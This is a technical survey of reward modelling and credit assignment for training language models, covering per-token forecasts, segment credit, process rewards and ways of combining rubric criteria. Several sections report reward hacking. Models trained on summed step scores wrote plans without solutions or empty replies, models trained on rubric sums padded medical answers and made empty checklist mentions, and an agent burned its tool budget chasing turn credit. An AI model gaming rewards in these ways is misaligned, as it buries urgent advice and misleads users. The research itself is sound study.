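An ordinary reward model produces a score at every token, but developers train and use only the last one, and the earlier scores are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes *temporally coherent reward modelling*, which makes the earlier scores useful without any new labels. It adds two penalties to the usual training, one for the gap between each token's score and the final score, and one for the gap between each token's score and the next token's. In both penalties, the later score is a fixed target, so that training moves the earlier scores without pulling the final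 score towards the early guesses.

The best way to keep the first penalty low is to output the average final score of replies that begin in the same way:

score of a prefix = expected score of the finished reply, given the prefix

A token's credit is the change it makes to this forecast. Suppose half the replies with a certain beginning score 8 and half score 2, so the forecast is 5. If the next token guarantees a score of 8, the forecast rises to 8 and the token's credit is 3.

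The study tested the forecasts by cutting two replies in half and checking whether the model gave the higher score to the one that people preferred in full. With most of the base models tested, ordinary reward models were right about 50% of the time. The new method raised accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% with the largest base model, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% with one of the smallest. On complete replies, its accuracy was always within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary version's.

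In one example, a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the reply gives 10 where it should give 8. The forecast drops sharply at the 10 and then partly recovers as correct numbers follow. The 13 raises the forecast more after a mistake than it would in a list without mistakes, where a good forecaster would already expect it and barely change its forecast. Another version of the reply lists all ten numbers correctly but adds an eleventh, which lowers its score because the user asked for ten.

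The paper cautions that such a score forecasts how the reply will turn out and doesn't measure the quality of the prefix. "To make pancakes, first" is useless as a reply but may have a high forecast, because replies that begin like that tend to become decent recipes. An opening phrase can get credit because good replies often contain it, even if it contributes nothing. The score also often jumps sharply at the marker that ends a reply, because until then the model could still add a mistake or fix one. The forecasts are only approximate, since their errors can be partly predicted from the forecasts themselves.

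Forecasts are also worse at finding mistakes than the best models trained on direct labels. On a test of locating the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, the new method averaged 44.9 out of 100 after training on whether final answers were correct. The best model of similar size trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5, although several other models trained on step labels scored below 44.9.

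Better forecasts didn't lead to better replies. Many developers train language models with a separate model that forecasts the final score, but a coherent reward model can do both the forecasting and the scoring. Using one model for both cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar scores on a validation set. In a variant that lightly retrained the forecaster, a judge preferred the resulting replies 33.7% of the time and those from ordinary training 34.3%.

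### Segments with their own right answers

In some tasks, the reward doesn't need to be divided because each segment has its own right answer. In *SD-GRPO*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put three, five or seven unrelated photographs side by side and trained models to describe each one. A program scored each description against a reference for that photograph. The score for the whole reply was the mean of these scores, and the number of photographs was fixed within each experiment, so the total was additive.

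Ordinary GRPO loses much of this information by averaging the scores within each reply. Suppose one reply describes the first photograph well (1) and the second badly (0), and another does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Kim and colleagues instead compare descriptions of the same photograph across replies, so training reinforces the good description in each reply and discourages the bad one.

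The waste grows with the number of segments. If the scores for S photographs are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between a reply's mean score and its score for any one photograph is 1/√S, which is 0.58 for three photographs and 0.38 for seven. The results broadly fit this pattern. For the smaller model, segment credit raised similarity to the references more with seven photographs (from 0.332 to 0.357) than with three (from 0.370 to 0.383).

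In a second task, models answered four questions about a set of charts. When they wrote out some reasoning before each answer, segment credit raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points. When they answered directly, the effect ranged from −1.7 to +1.9 points. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to misplaced credit, which builds up over long segments, whereas the direct answers were only a few tokens long.

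The third task was to write captions for the lettered parts of scientific figures. These captions depend on one another, since the caption for part (b) may use a term explained in the caption for part (a). Segment credit alone did no better than a single score for the whole response. GPT-4o graded the captions out of 5. For one model, both methods got 2.30, and for the other, segment credit got 2.36 and the single score got 2.40. Averaging the two kinds of credit gave the best grades, 2.37 and 2.45. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the captions from averaged credit over those from either method alone by 8.5 to 17.5 percentage points. The whole-response score seems to add information about how the captions fit together that the segment scores lack.

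### Credit can work when value isn't additive

Segment credit depends on additivity only in tasks like the photographs, where the whole score is the sum or mean of independent scores. The grapefruit reply shows that credit can work without additivity. With prefix differences, the juice sentence gets 2 at the start of a reply and the tablet sentence gets 4, so the model learns to start with the tablet sentence. Adding the juice sentence then gets −7 and stopping gets 0, so the model learns to stop. This produces the best of the four replies, even though no fixed values for the two sentences could add up to the correct values for all four.

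This is possible because a language model generates each token based on what it has already written. It can learn that a sentence is good in one place and bad in another, so a sentence's credit can depend on where it appears.

Cao and colleagues prove that dividing the reward by Shapley values doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the credits for any complete reply add up to its original score. The proof doesn't assume that the reward model is additive. If a divided reward trains a model faster, that is evidence that the credit was usefully placed, but not that a segment would earn the same credit in another reply. Only a swap test could show that. For example, the number 10 loses points in a list of Fibonacci numbers but should gain them in a list of even numbers.

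### How much does finer credit help?

The table compares training on a single score with training on finer credit. The first three rows come from Cao and colleagues, and the last two from *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026), in which a model finds a document by writing its identifier token by token.

| Task and measure | Single score | Finer credit |
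|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, average reward | 6.86 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, average reward | 1.60 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions, average reward | 6.93 | 7.31 |
| Document search (MS MARCO), top result correct | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| Document search (Natural Questions), top result correct | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The large gains in the first two rows are in the reward that the models were trained to maximize, so they may exaggerate the improvement. The improvement was smaller when outside models judged the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the summaries from Shapley credit 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred Shapley credit's replies to instructions 56.3% of the time.

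Giving credit to smaller parts of a response seems to help most when one mistake can ruin a long piece of work. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) added credit for individual tokens, derived from a model that scores reasoning steps, to a reward for correct final answers in mathematics. The model reached the same test performance in a third to a quarter of the training steps, and the improvements were concentrated on competition-level problems, which need longer chains of reasoning.

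Results can also depend on the test. When Zhao and colleagues used the implicit credits to set how much each token counted, one 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, rose from 40.8% to 50.6%, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

Chen and colleagues warn that dividing credit very finely can make training unstable. A preference between two replies is a noisy signal, and splitting it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. In their experiments, dividing credit only among tokens was more likely to go wrong early in training when the model learned in large steps, while dividing it only among sentences stayed comparatively steady. Token credit still helped when combined with sentence credit. The judge preferred replies from the full method, which uses both, to replies from sentence credit alone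 by 54.5% to 35.4%.

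## What happens when a model is trained on the sum of its part scores?

Many developers score the parts of a response separately instead of dividing up one score. They then add up the scores and train the model to raise the total. A sum allows *compensation*, meaning success on some parts can make up for failure on others.

Suppose a user writes "My kitchen smells of gas. What should I do?" and a developer scores two replies against five criteria:

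| Criterion | Weight | Reply P | Reply Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get out and phone the gas emergency line | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why gas has a smell | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lists common causes of leaks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Describes how engineers find leaks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends a yearly boiler check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Reply P is a single sentence of urgent advice. Reply Q is four tidy paragraphs about gas that never tell the user to leave, yet it scores higher. The developer could fix this by raising the first weight to 8, but the problem would return if someone added another easy criterion worth 2.

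A reply that met all five criteria would score 12, so the best reply still gets the highest total. Compensation would do little harm if the model could reliably meet every criterion. But training compares only the replies the model writes. If the essential part is hard and the others are easy, the model can raise its total fastest by producing more of the easy parts.

### Plans without solutions

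A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, then used its scores to train other models. In the usual method, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

In one of their examples, a model wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of calculation, four of them wrong:

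- Planning: 0.97, 0.75, 0.99
- Calculation: 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

The total is 2.54, which looks like success. But the three planning steps alone add up to 2.71, so the model would have scored higher if it had stopped before calculating anything. More planning would have raised the total further.

Models trained on such sums learned to do that. When one of them had to add three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven numbered steps about which identities to use. The last step was to add up the results, but the model hadn't calculated any.

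Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum:

value of a response = min(r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ)

where each r is the score of one step. The failed solution is now worth −0.70, and no amount of extra planning can raise that. Every step up to and including the worst one gets −0.70 as its credit, and later steps get nothing. (In practice, the researchers used a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.)

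When the model was trained on the sum of its part scores, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. When it was trained on the minimum part score instead, the average rose to 49.3.

The minimum doesn't fall when steps are missing, though. The three planning steps have a minimum of 0.75, so stopping after the plan still scores higher than a solution with a mistake in it. After about 270 training steps, the model was leaving out the solution entirely and replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or writing nothing. The process reward model reads the steps in order, so it scores each one without seeing whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues largely solved this by also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average to 53.3. Training on the sum collapsed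 at training step 25 with or without this check.

Averages can also reward padding, as FActScore does. In the training described in *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward and an overall verdict made up the rest. The reward and the number of steps rose together. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that several studies have found models that add correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right.

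### A video editor that ran out of time

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers. Depending on the task, it had to choose shots, put them in order, trim them, or add sound and transitions. The model worked in turns, often dozens of them, and used tools to inspect the footage. A judge model scored each turn, and a separate procedure scored the finished edit. The researchers combined the two:

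credit of a turn = credit for the finished edit + λ × credit for the turn itself

They tried a fixed λ of 0.5 and a version in which λ fell to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates.

| Training | Runs that hit a limit | Tool calls per run | Score for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 61 | 0.284 |
| Finished edit only | 0.3% | 52 | 0.413 |
| Fixed turn credit | 44.1% | 166 | 0.334 |
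| Turn credit that fades out | 6.2% | 100 | 0.447 |

With fixed turn credit, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often used up its budget before delivering anything. After update 30, its scores for turns continued to rise while its scores for finished edits fell. Its final score on choosing shots was 0.482, compared with 0.478 for selecting every available shot.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of summing part scores. The researchers compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in other runs, so a longer run didn't automatically collect more points. But a sensible-looking inspection could earn credit even if the run never produced an edit, so good turns could partly make up for a missing result.

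Turn credit also helped in the longest task, which was adding sound and transitions. The untrained model's runs had the most even mix of good and bad turns in that task. Fixed turn credit scored 0.239, compared with 0.201 for training on the finished edit alone, and turn credit that faded out scored 0.293.

### Adding up medical criteria

Planning steps and editing turns are segments. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for judging replies to one request, so adding up its scores gives a sum over criteria. Experiments with rubrics therefore don't directly test whether the scores of sentences can be added. The usual reward is

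reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps this formula but leaves out some criteria at random during training, to make the reward harder to exploit. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct ranking of replies by the number of criteria each one meets. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores how the criteria depend on one another.

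The 2026 ProRubric paper, which presents a method for combining criteria, tested whether the sum itself does harm. In the experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on medical questions, most of which had a few dozen criteria. A judge model gave a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of those verdicts.

They then tested the model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, using criteria it hadn't trained on. *Coverage* is its score on the benchmark's detailed rubrics. *Appropriateness* is its score on a smaller set of criteria from physicians, such as whether a reply handles emergencies clearly and asks for missing information. Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average reply grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

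One test message was just "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum answered with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two criteria that applied. The first was to convey the right amount of urgency without burying the advice to seek care. The second was to ask for the missing details or explain what to do in the likely situations.

### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric uses another model to sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description, including what would make a reply fail. If group g has weight W_g, then

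reward = (W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + ... + Wₖzₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + ... + Wₖ)

Here z_g is 1 if all of group g's requirements are met and its failure condition doesn't apply, and 0 otherwise. A group's weight is the total weight of its original criteria.

In one example, a patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric sorts them into four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). If a reply meets every emergency criterion except one with a weight of 10, a sum gives it 49 of the 59 points, while ProRubric gives it none. Meeting that last criterion therefore adds 59 points under ProRubric instead of 10. But if a reply meets none of the emergency criteria, meeting just one adds nothing under ProRubric.

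A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. A reply that covers the possible causes perfectly but fails to recognize the emergency scores 118 points, while a reply that does the reverse scores 59.

The researchers also trained models on the original criteria, word for word and combined in different ways, to find out how much of any improvement came from the rule and how much from the rewriting. In one version, all the criteria in a group had to hold. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave the reply one score from 1 to 10. The table shows each trained version's average over three training runs.

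| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

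Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness the model had lost. Coverage also rose slightly. Shorter replies weren't much more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

The overall score did slightly better than grouping, but the two methods differ in more than their formulas. A judge who gives one score for the whole reply can also mark it down for faults that no criterion mentions, such as burying the main advice.

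The failure of the new weights is harder to interpret. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, which were 13.5% of all criteria. They also gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight and penalized replies for recommending needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have had only about 38% of the positive weight after these changes, so the others could easily outweigh them. A much larger increase might have worked better.

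All-or-nothing groups don't seem essential. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group reached 36.3 for appropriateness. Putting all the criteria into one group reached 36.9, but coverage was lower, at 33.5. Training compared eight replies to each question, and with a single group, about two thirds of these sets had identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from comparing the replies in them.

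### The reward for an empty mention

Before any training, the researchers also measured the incentives directly. They edited the model's replies and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item on the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
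| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

When the part scores were summed, adding an empty mention raised a reply's score eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. If the two effects add up, a reply that did both would gain about 6 points.

Grouping the original criteria removed the reward for empty mentions, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by less than a point. The untrained model probably failed many of the groups already, and a reply can't lose points for a group it has already failed. So grouping seems to have helped mainly by reducing the reward for parts that are easy to include, and much less by increasing the reward for the essential part.

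### How far the result extends

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. Even ProRubric encouraged the model to write much more, since unrequested but correct material could still complete another group. When the model was trained on the sum, a strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little.

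The researchers got much better results by training another copy of the model to imitate ready-made replies, each the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those replies may have been better to begin with, but the result suggests that rubric scores can help choose among a few replies even if they are a poor target for long training.

The effect of training on the sum also varied between subjects. In a separate test, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness, including whether a reply answered the main request first and left out unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

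| Subject | Trained on the sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Nobody has explained why writing improved when models were trained on the sum. One possibility is that the models work new material into a story or essay instead of adding it at the end.

Science rubrics require content such as a derivation, which a model can't supply by merely naming it. In 195 of 300 science replies, adding an empty mention left the reward unchanged. The model had to add real material to gain points, but this still made its answers less focused. Grouping the original science criteria, or giving one overall score, recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. So in science, rewriting the criteria mattered more than changing the scoring rule. The science rubrics were also much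 shorter, with 7.5 criteria on average, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

Compensation can even be desirable. A good survey of research methods can make up for missing one obscure method by including two others. On a benchmark of such questions, the model trained on the sum scored 62.9 and the one trained with ProRubric scored 61.1, but the gap was small compared with the variation between training runs.

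All of these scores came from AI judges, which sometimes disagreed sharply. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1). The fall in medical appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 is based on its scores. Under a second judge, from the same family as the one used in training, the score fell from 78.0 to 69.8.

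The judges disagreed more when they compared whole science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained one in 15. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, so the evidence that training on the sum did harm is much stronger there.

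### Were the rubrics incomplete?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar reversal and explained it differently. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge, then asked three stronger models to compare its replies with those of the untrained model. The stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

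After training, the model's replies were nearly three times as long. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges gave it 1.07 points more for completeness but 2.91 less for conciseness, 1.10 less for relevance and 0.85 less for factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics left out too many faults. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for containing something, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for being correct or avoiding something.

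If most criteria are met by including something, the model can often meet another by adding a sentence, so a sum over criteria behaves rather like a sum over sentences. But the reward doesn't rise when the model repeats itself, as it would with a true sum over sentences.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used a weighted sum as their reward and never tried another way of combining the scores, so their results can't separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of adding up the existing ones. They describe their evidence as correlational, and they trained only once in each setting.

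The ProRubric experiment provides some evidence for both explanations. Grouping the medical criteria helped without adding any new ones, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers also tried adding one criterion to every rubric, requiring the reply to answer the question, stay on topic and suit the person asking.

| Rule | Original criteria | With the extra criterion |
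|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

When the model was trained on the sum, adding the extra criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria had. The improvement isn't surprising, since the extra criterion had a large weight and measured nearly the same qualities as the physicians' criteria, but it shows that training on a sum can discourage a fault better when a criterion covers it.

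Combining the two remedies gives nearly the sum of their separate gains. The interaction between them is 43.1 − 34.2 − 36.8 + 26.0 = −1.9, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. A developer who can write a missing criterion therefore has good reason to do so under either rule.

But grouping requires the judge to check several requirements at once, and weak judges are bad at this. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that all three stronger judges rejected. The most common mistake, in 32.9% of cases, was to accept a reply that did only one of the things a criterion required. Each of the four groups in the car accident example replaces an average of eight criteria. With a weak judge, it may be safer to ask for a separate verdict on each criterion and have a program check that every verdict in the group is positive.

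## Which other ways of combining part scores are in use?

A developer who doesn't trust a sum of part scores can keep the same criteria and verdicts and change only the *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines the verdicts into one score. This change alone can reverse which of two replies scores higher.

### One set of scores, five rules

Suppose a user asks how to cook dried kidney beans. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin that a hard boil destroys, so the criterion about boiling is essential. A grader scores each criterion from 0 to 1. Reply P mentions boiling but gives no boiling time. It also converts no quantities, so the last criterion doesn't apply to it.

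| Criterion | Reply P | Reply Q |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the hard boil (essential) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Explains soaking | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gives a simmering time | 1 | 0.8 |
| Explains how to tell when the beans are done | 1 | 0.8 |
| Converts any quantities correctly | – | 0.8 |

The gate in the next table gives a reply its sum if it fully meets the essential criterion, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | P | Q | Better reply | What the rule assumes |
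|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 4.2 | Q | Any success can make up for any failure |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.84 | P | The same, but only the average level matters |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.8 | Q | A reply is only as good as its worst part |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.41 | P | Each part scales the value of the others |
| Gate | 0 | 4.2 | Q | Nothing else counts without the essential part |

Q wins under the sum only because it attempted the conversions. Without them, its sum would drop to 3.4, but its mean would rise slightly, to 0.85. Scoring by the mean therefore discourages a model from attempting parts it does less well than the rest of the response.

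The minimum, which Cheng and colleagues used for steps in mathematics, ignores most improvements. Q scores 0.8 on four criteria, so improving only three of them would not change its minimum. A product rises with every improvement unless another score is 0, but it can be low when there are many criteria, even if each score is high. Ten scores of 0.9 give a product of only 0.35. If no score is 0, taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, but no change of scale can turn a minimum or a gate into one.

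A gate gives P the same score as a blank page. It also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a reply must pass ten essential criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, a perfect reply will fail about 40% of the time (assuming the mistakes are independent).

### Leaving the formula to the judge

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. *Explicit* aggregation is the usual weighted sum of a judge model's yes-or-no verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a typical mistake. In *implicit* aggregation, the judge reads the reply and all the criteria, then gives a single score from 1 to 10. This removes the need to choose numerical weights, but it also hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

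Gunjal and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall. It raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. Those figures mostly measure the benefit of having a rubric, not of replacing the sum. The researchers say that fixed sums can be brittle but are easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to developers. The ProRubric experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives more direct evidence that one overall score can do less harm than a sum.

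The less important criteria were still useful. A model trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9% on a HealthBench sample, while one trained on the full lists scored 37.2%. Removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance gave a score of 38.8%, so the labels didn't help.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging one criterion at a time. If a judge compares two replies on K equally weighted criteria at once, each criterion supplies only 1/K of the signal, and the verdict's information about each criterion shrinks roughly as 1/K². With ten criteria, that is about a hundredth of the information from judging a criterion alone. The argument is informal. It also applies to a sum if the training program receives only the total, but a developer who uses a sum can still look up the separate verdicts.

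### Gates

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and the reward is

reward = gate × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ)

Here each w is a weight and each s a score. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score below 1. Otherwise it is 1. This gate is more lenient than the one in the kidney bean example. P would keep its 3.5 points, since it has only one essential criterion, at exactly 0.5. A further gate sets the reward to 0 if the reply gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

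Models trained with the new method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Models trained only on whether the final answer was correct averaged between 76.4 and 77.4. The new method added the gate but also changed the criteria and the scoring, so this comparison can't show how much the gate contributed.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the verdicts more reliable, which matters more when one mistake can erase the whole reward. If a criterion concerns a time of day, for example, a model copies the time from the reply without seeing the correct answer, and an ordinary program compares that time with the correct one. On replies designed to win undeserved credit, these checks reduced the rate of wrongly accepted criteria from 21.2% to 18.0%, which is still high.

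*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses a gate for completeness. A run that hits the length limit before finishing gets a fixed −0.5 instead of a rubric score. That could discourage endless preparation like that seen in the film-trailer experiment. But the size of the penalty needs care, because a finished run loses 0.6 if it shows no reasoning. If its rubric score were 0, it would score slightly lower than a run that never finished.

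### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product in the safety training for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for a reply to a safety-related request as

reward = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the reply fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score, h, can be high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal clearly and offers safe alternatives.

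With invented scores for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), a detailed but seriously unsafe reply gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Making a reply more helpful also raises the product less when the reply is less safe. Raising h from 0.4 to 0.9 adds 0.5 if s is 1, but only 0.05 if s is 0.1.

The product is 0 both for a perfectly safe reply that is useless and for a helpful reply that is dangerous. This tie is less common when a good refusal counts as helpful.

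Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made replies to ambiguous requests safer and made the model more helpful. They compared it with training that taught the model either to comply or to refuse, so the result doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them. Both scores are for the complete final answer, so s can be low when two sentences that are harmless separately are dangerous together, provided the model that assigns s detects the danger.

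### Criteria with prerequisites

A gate usually makes everything depend on a few essential criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* describes GEAR, which lets any criterion depend on particular others. For example, credit for using evidence may depend on getting the facts right, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat may apply only if the reply gives medical advice.

A model reads the request and the rubric and draws these links in advance. During training, each score shrinks if its prerequisite is in doubt:

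adjusted score = judge's score × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its prerequisite fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion applies only when the prerequisite holds. Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.25 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite. The bracket equals 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the score for evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.36. GEAR still takes a weighted sum at the end, but what a criterion adds to it now depends on the score of its prerequisite.

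The table gives average scores on three benchmarks, covering medicine, writing and law, after training with each rule.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate on the same links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum, with the prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the sum, probably because it discarded too much of the credit that replies deserved. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 23% of that credit, while GEAR kept about 65%. Just over half of GEAR's advantage over the sum came from stating the prerequisites in the criteria, since a plain sum improved by that much when they were added.

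GEAR can only reduce a criterion's contribution when something else is missing. It can't represent alternatives or criteria that exclude each other, so it wouldn't help with the user who wants exactly one restaurant.

### Verdicts as evidence

Exam boards often estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers instead of just counting marks. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply this idea to replies. In their method, Rubric Response Theory, each reply has one underlying quality, z, and each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good replies from bad ones. Then

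chance of passing = Φ(a × (z − b))

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the request and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most replies are near the average.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1. One reply fails only the hardest criterion, and another fails only the easiest. An equally weighted sum gives both replies the same score. With a standard normal prior, Rubric Response Theory scores the first at about 0.34 and the second at about 0.25, because a good reply rarely fails an easy criterion.

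A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these estimates met a share of criteria 1.7 percentage points higher than when trained on summed points. The gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points on the harder medical and science criteria. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method can also pick the most informative criteria to check, and with half as many checks it came within 0.1 points of training on the full sum.

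The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, and that once we know a reply's quality, knowing one verdict doesn't help us predict another. Yazdani and colleagues' predictions suggest that this is only partly true. When they used a reply's verdicts on the other criteria to predict whether it would pass a given one, they ranked a passing reply above a failing one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

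A more serious problem for safety is that a criterion can be very important yet a poor indicator of general quality. If replies about gas leaks are equally likely to mention the emergency number whether they are otherwise good or bad, that criterion has low discrimination, and omitting the number hardly lowers the reward.

### Linear, binary and saturating scores

A developer has to decide how to express verdicts before adding them up. For each criterion, a judge model can supply a raw score, which is the log probability it gives to "Yes" minus the log probability it gives to "No". Fan and colleagues compared five rules for using these scores. A *linear* rule adds the raw scores. A *binary* rule counts how many are at least 0. A *saturating* rule first converts each score to a probability. A *pairwise* rule uses only whether each reply beats, ties with or loses to each of the others on a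 criterion. Their own rule clips extreme scores to a range calculated from the current group of replies.

Suppose one reply has raw scores of 30, −6 and −6, and another has 8, 8 and −6. The first scores higher under the linear rule, 18 to 10, although it meets only one criterion. Fan and colleagues' rule limits scores here to between −6 and 8, so the 30 becomes 8 and the second reply scores higher, 10 to −4. Criteria with equal weights can therefore affect the total unequally, because a judge may be much more confident about some criteria than others.

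The first two columns of figures show how often each rule put a whole group of replies in the right order. The last column shows scores on a writing benchmark after training. The untrained model scored 43.3.

| Rule | PointRubric, Mistral-7B as judge | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B as judge | Writing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.3% | 37.0% | 45.8 |
| Binary | 31.4% | 17.2% | not tested |
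| Saturating | 74.6% | 36.1% | 48.5 |
| Pairwise | 66.0% | 38.8% | not tested |
| Clipped | 77.2% | 42.1% | 52.2 |

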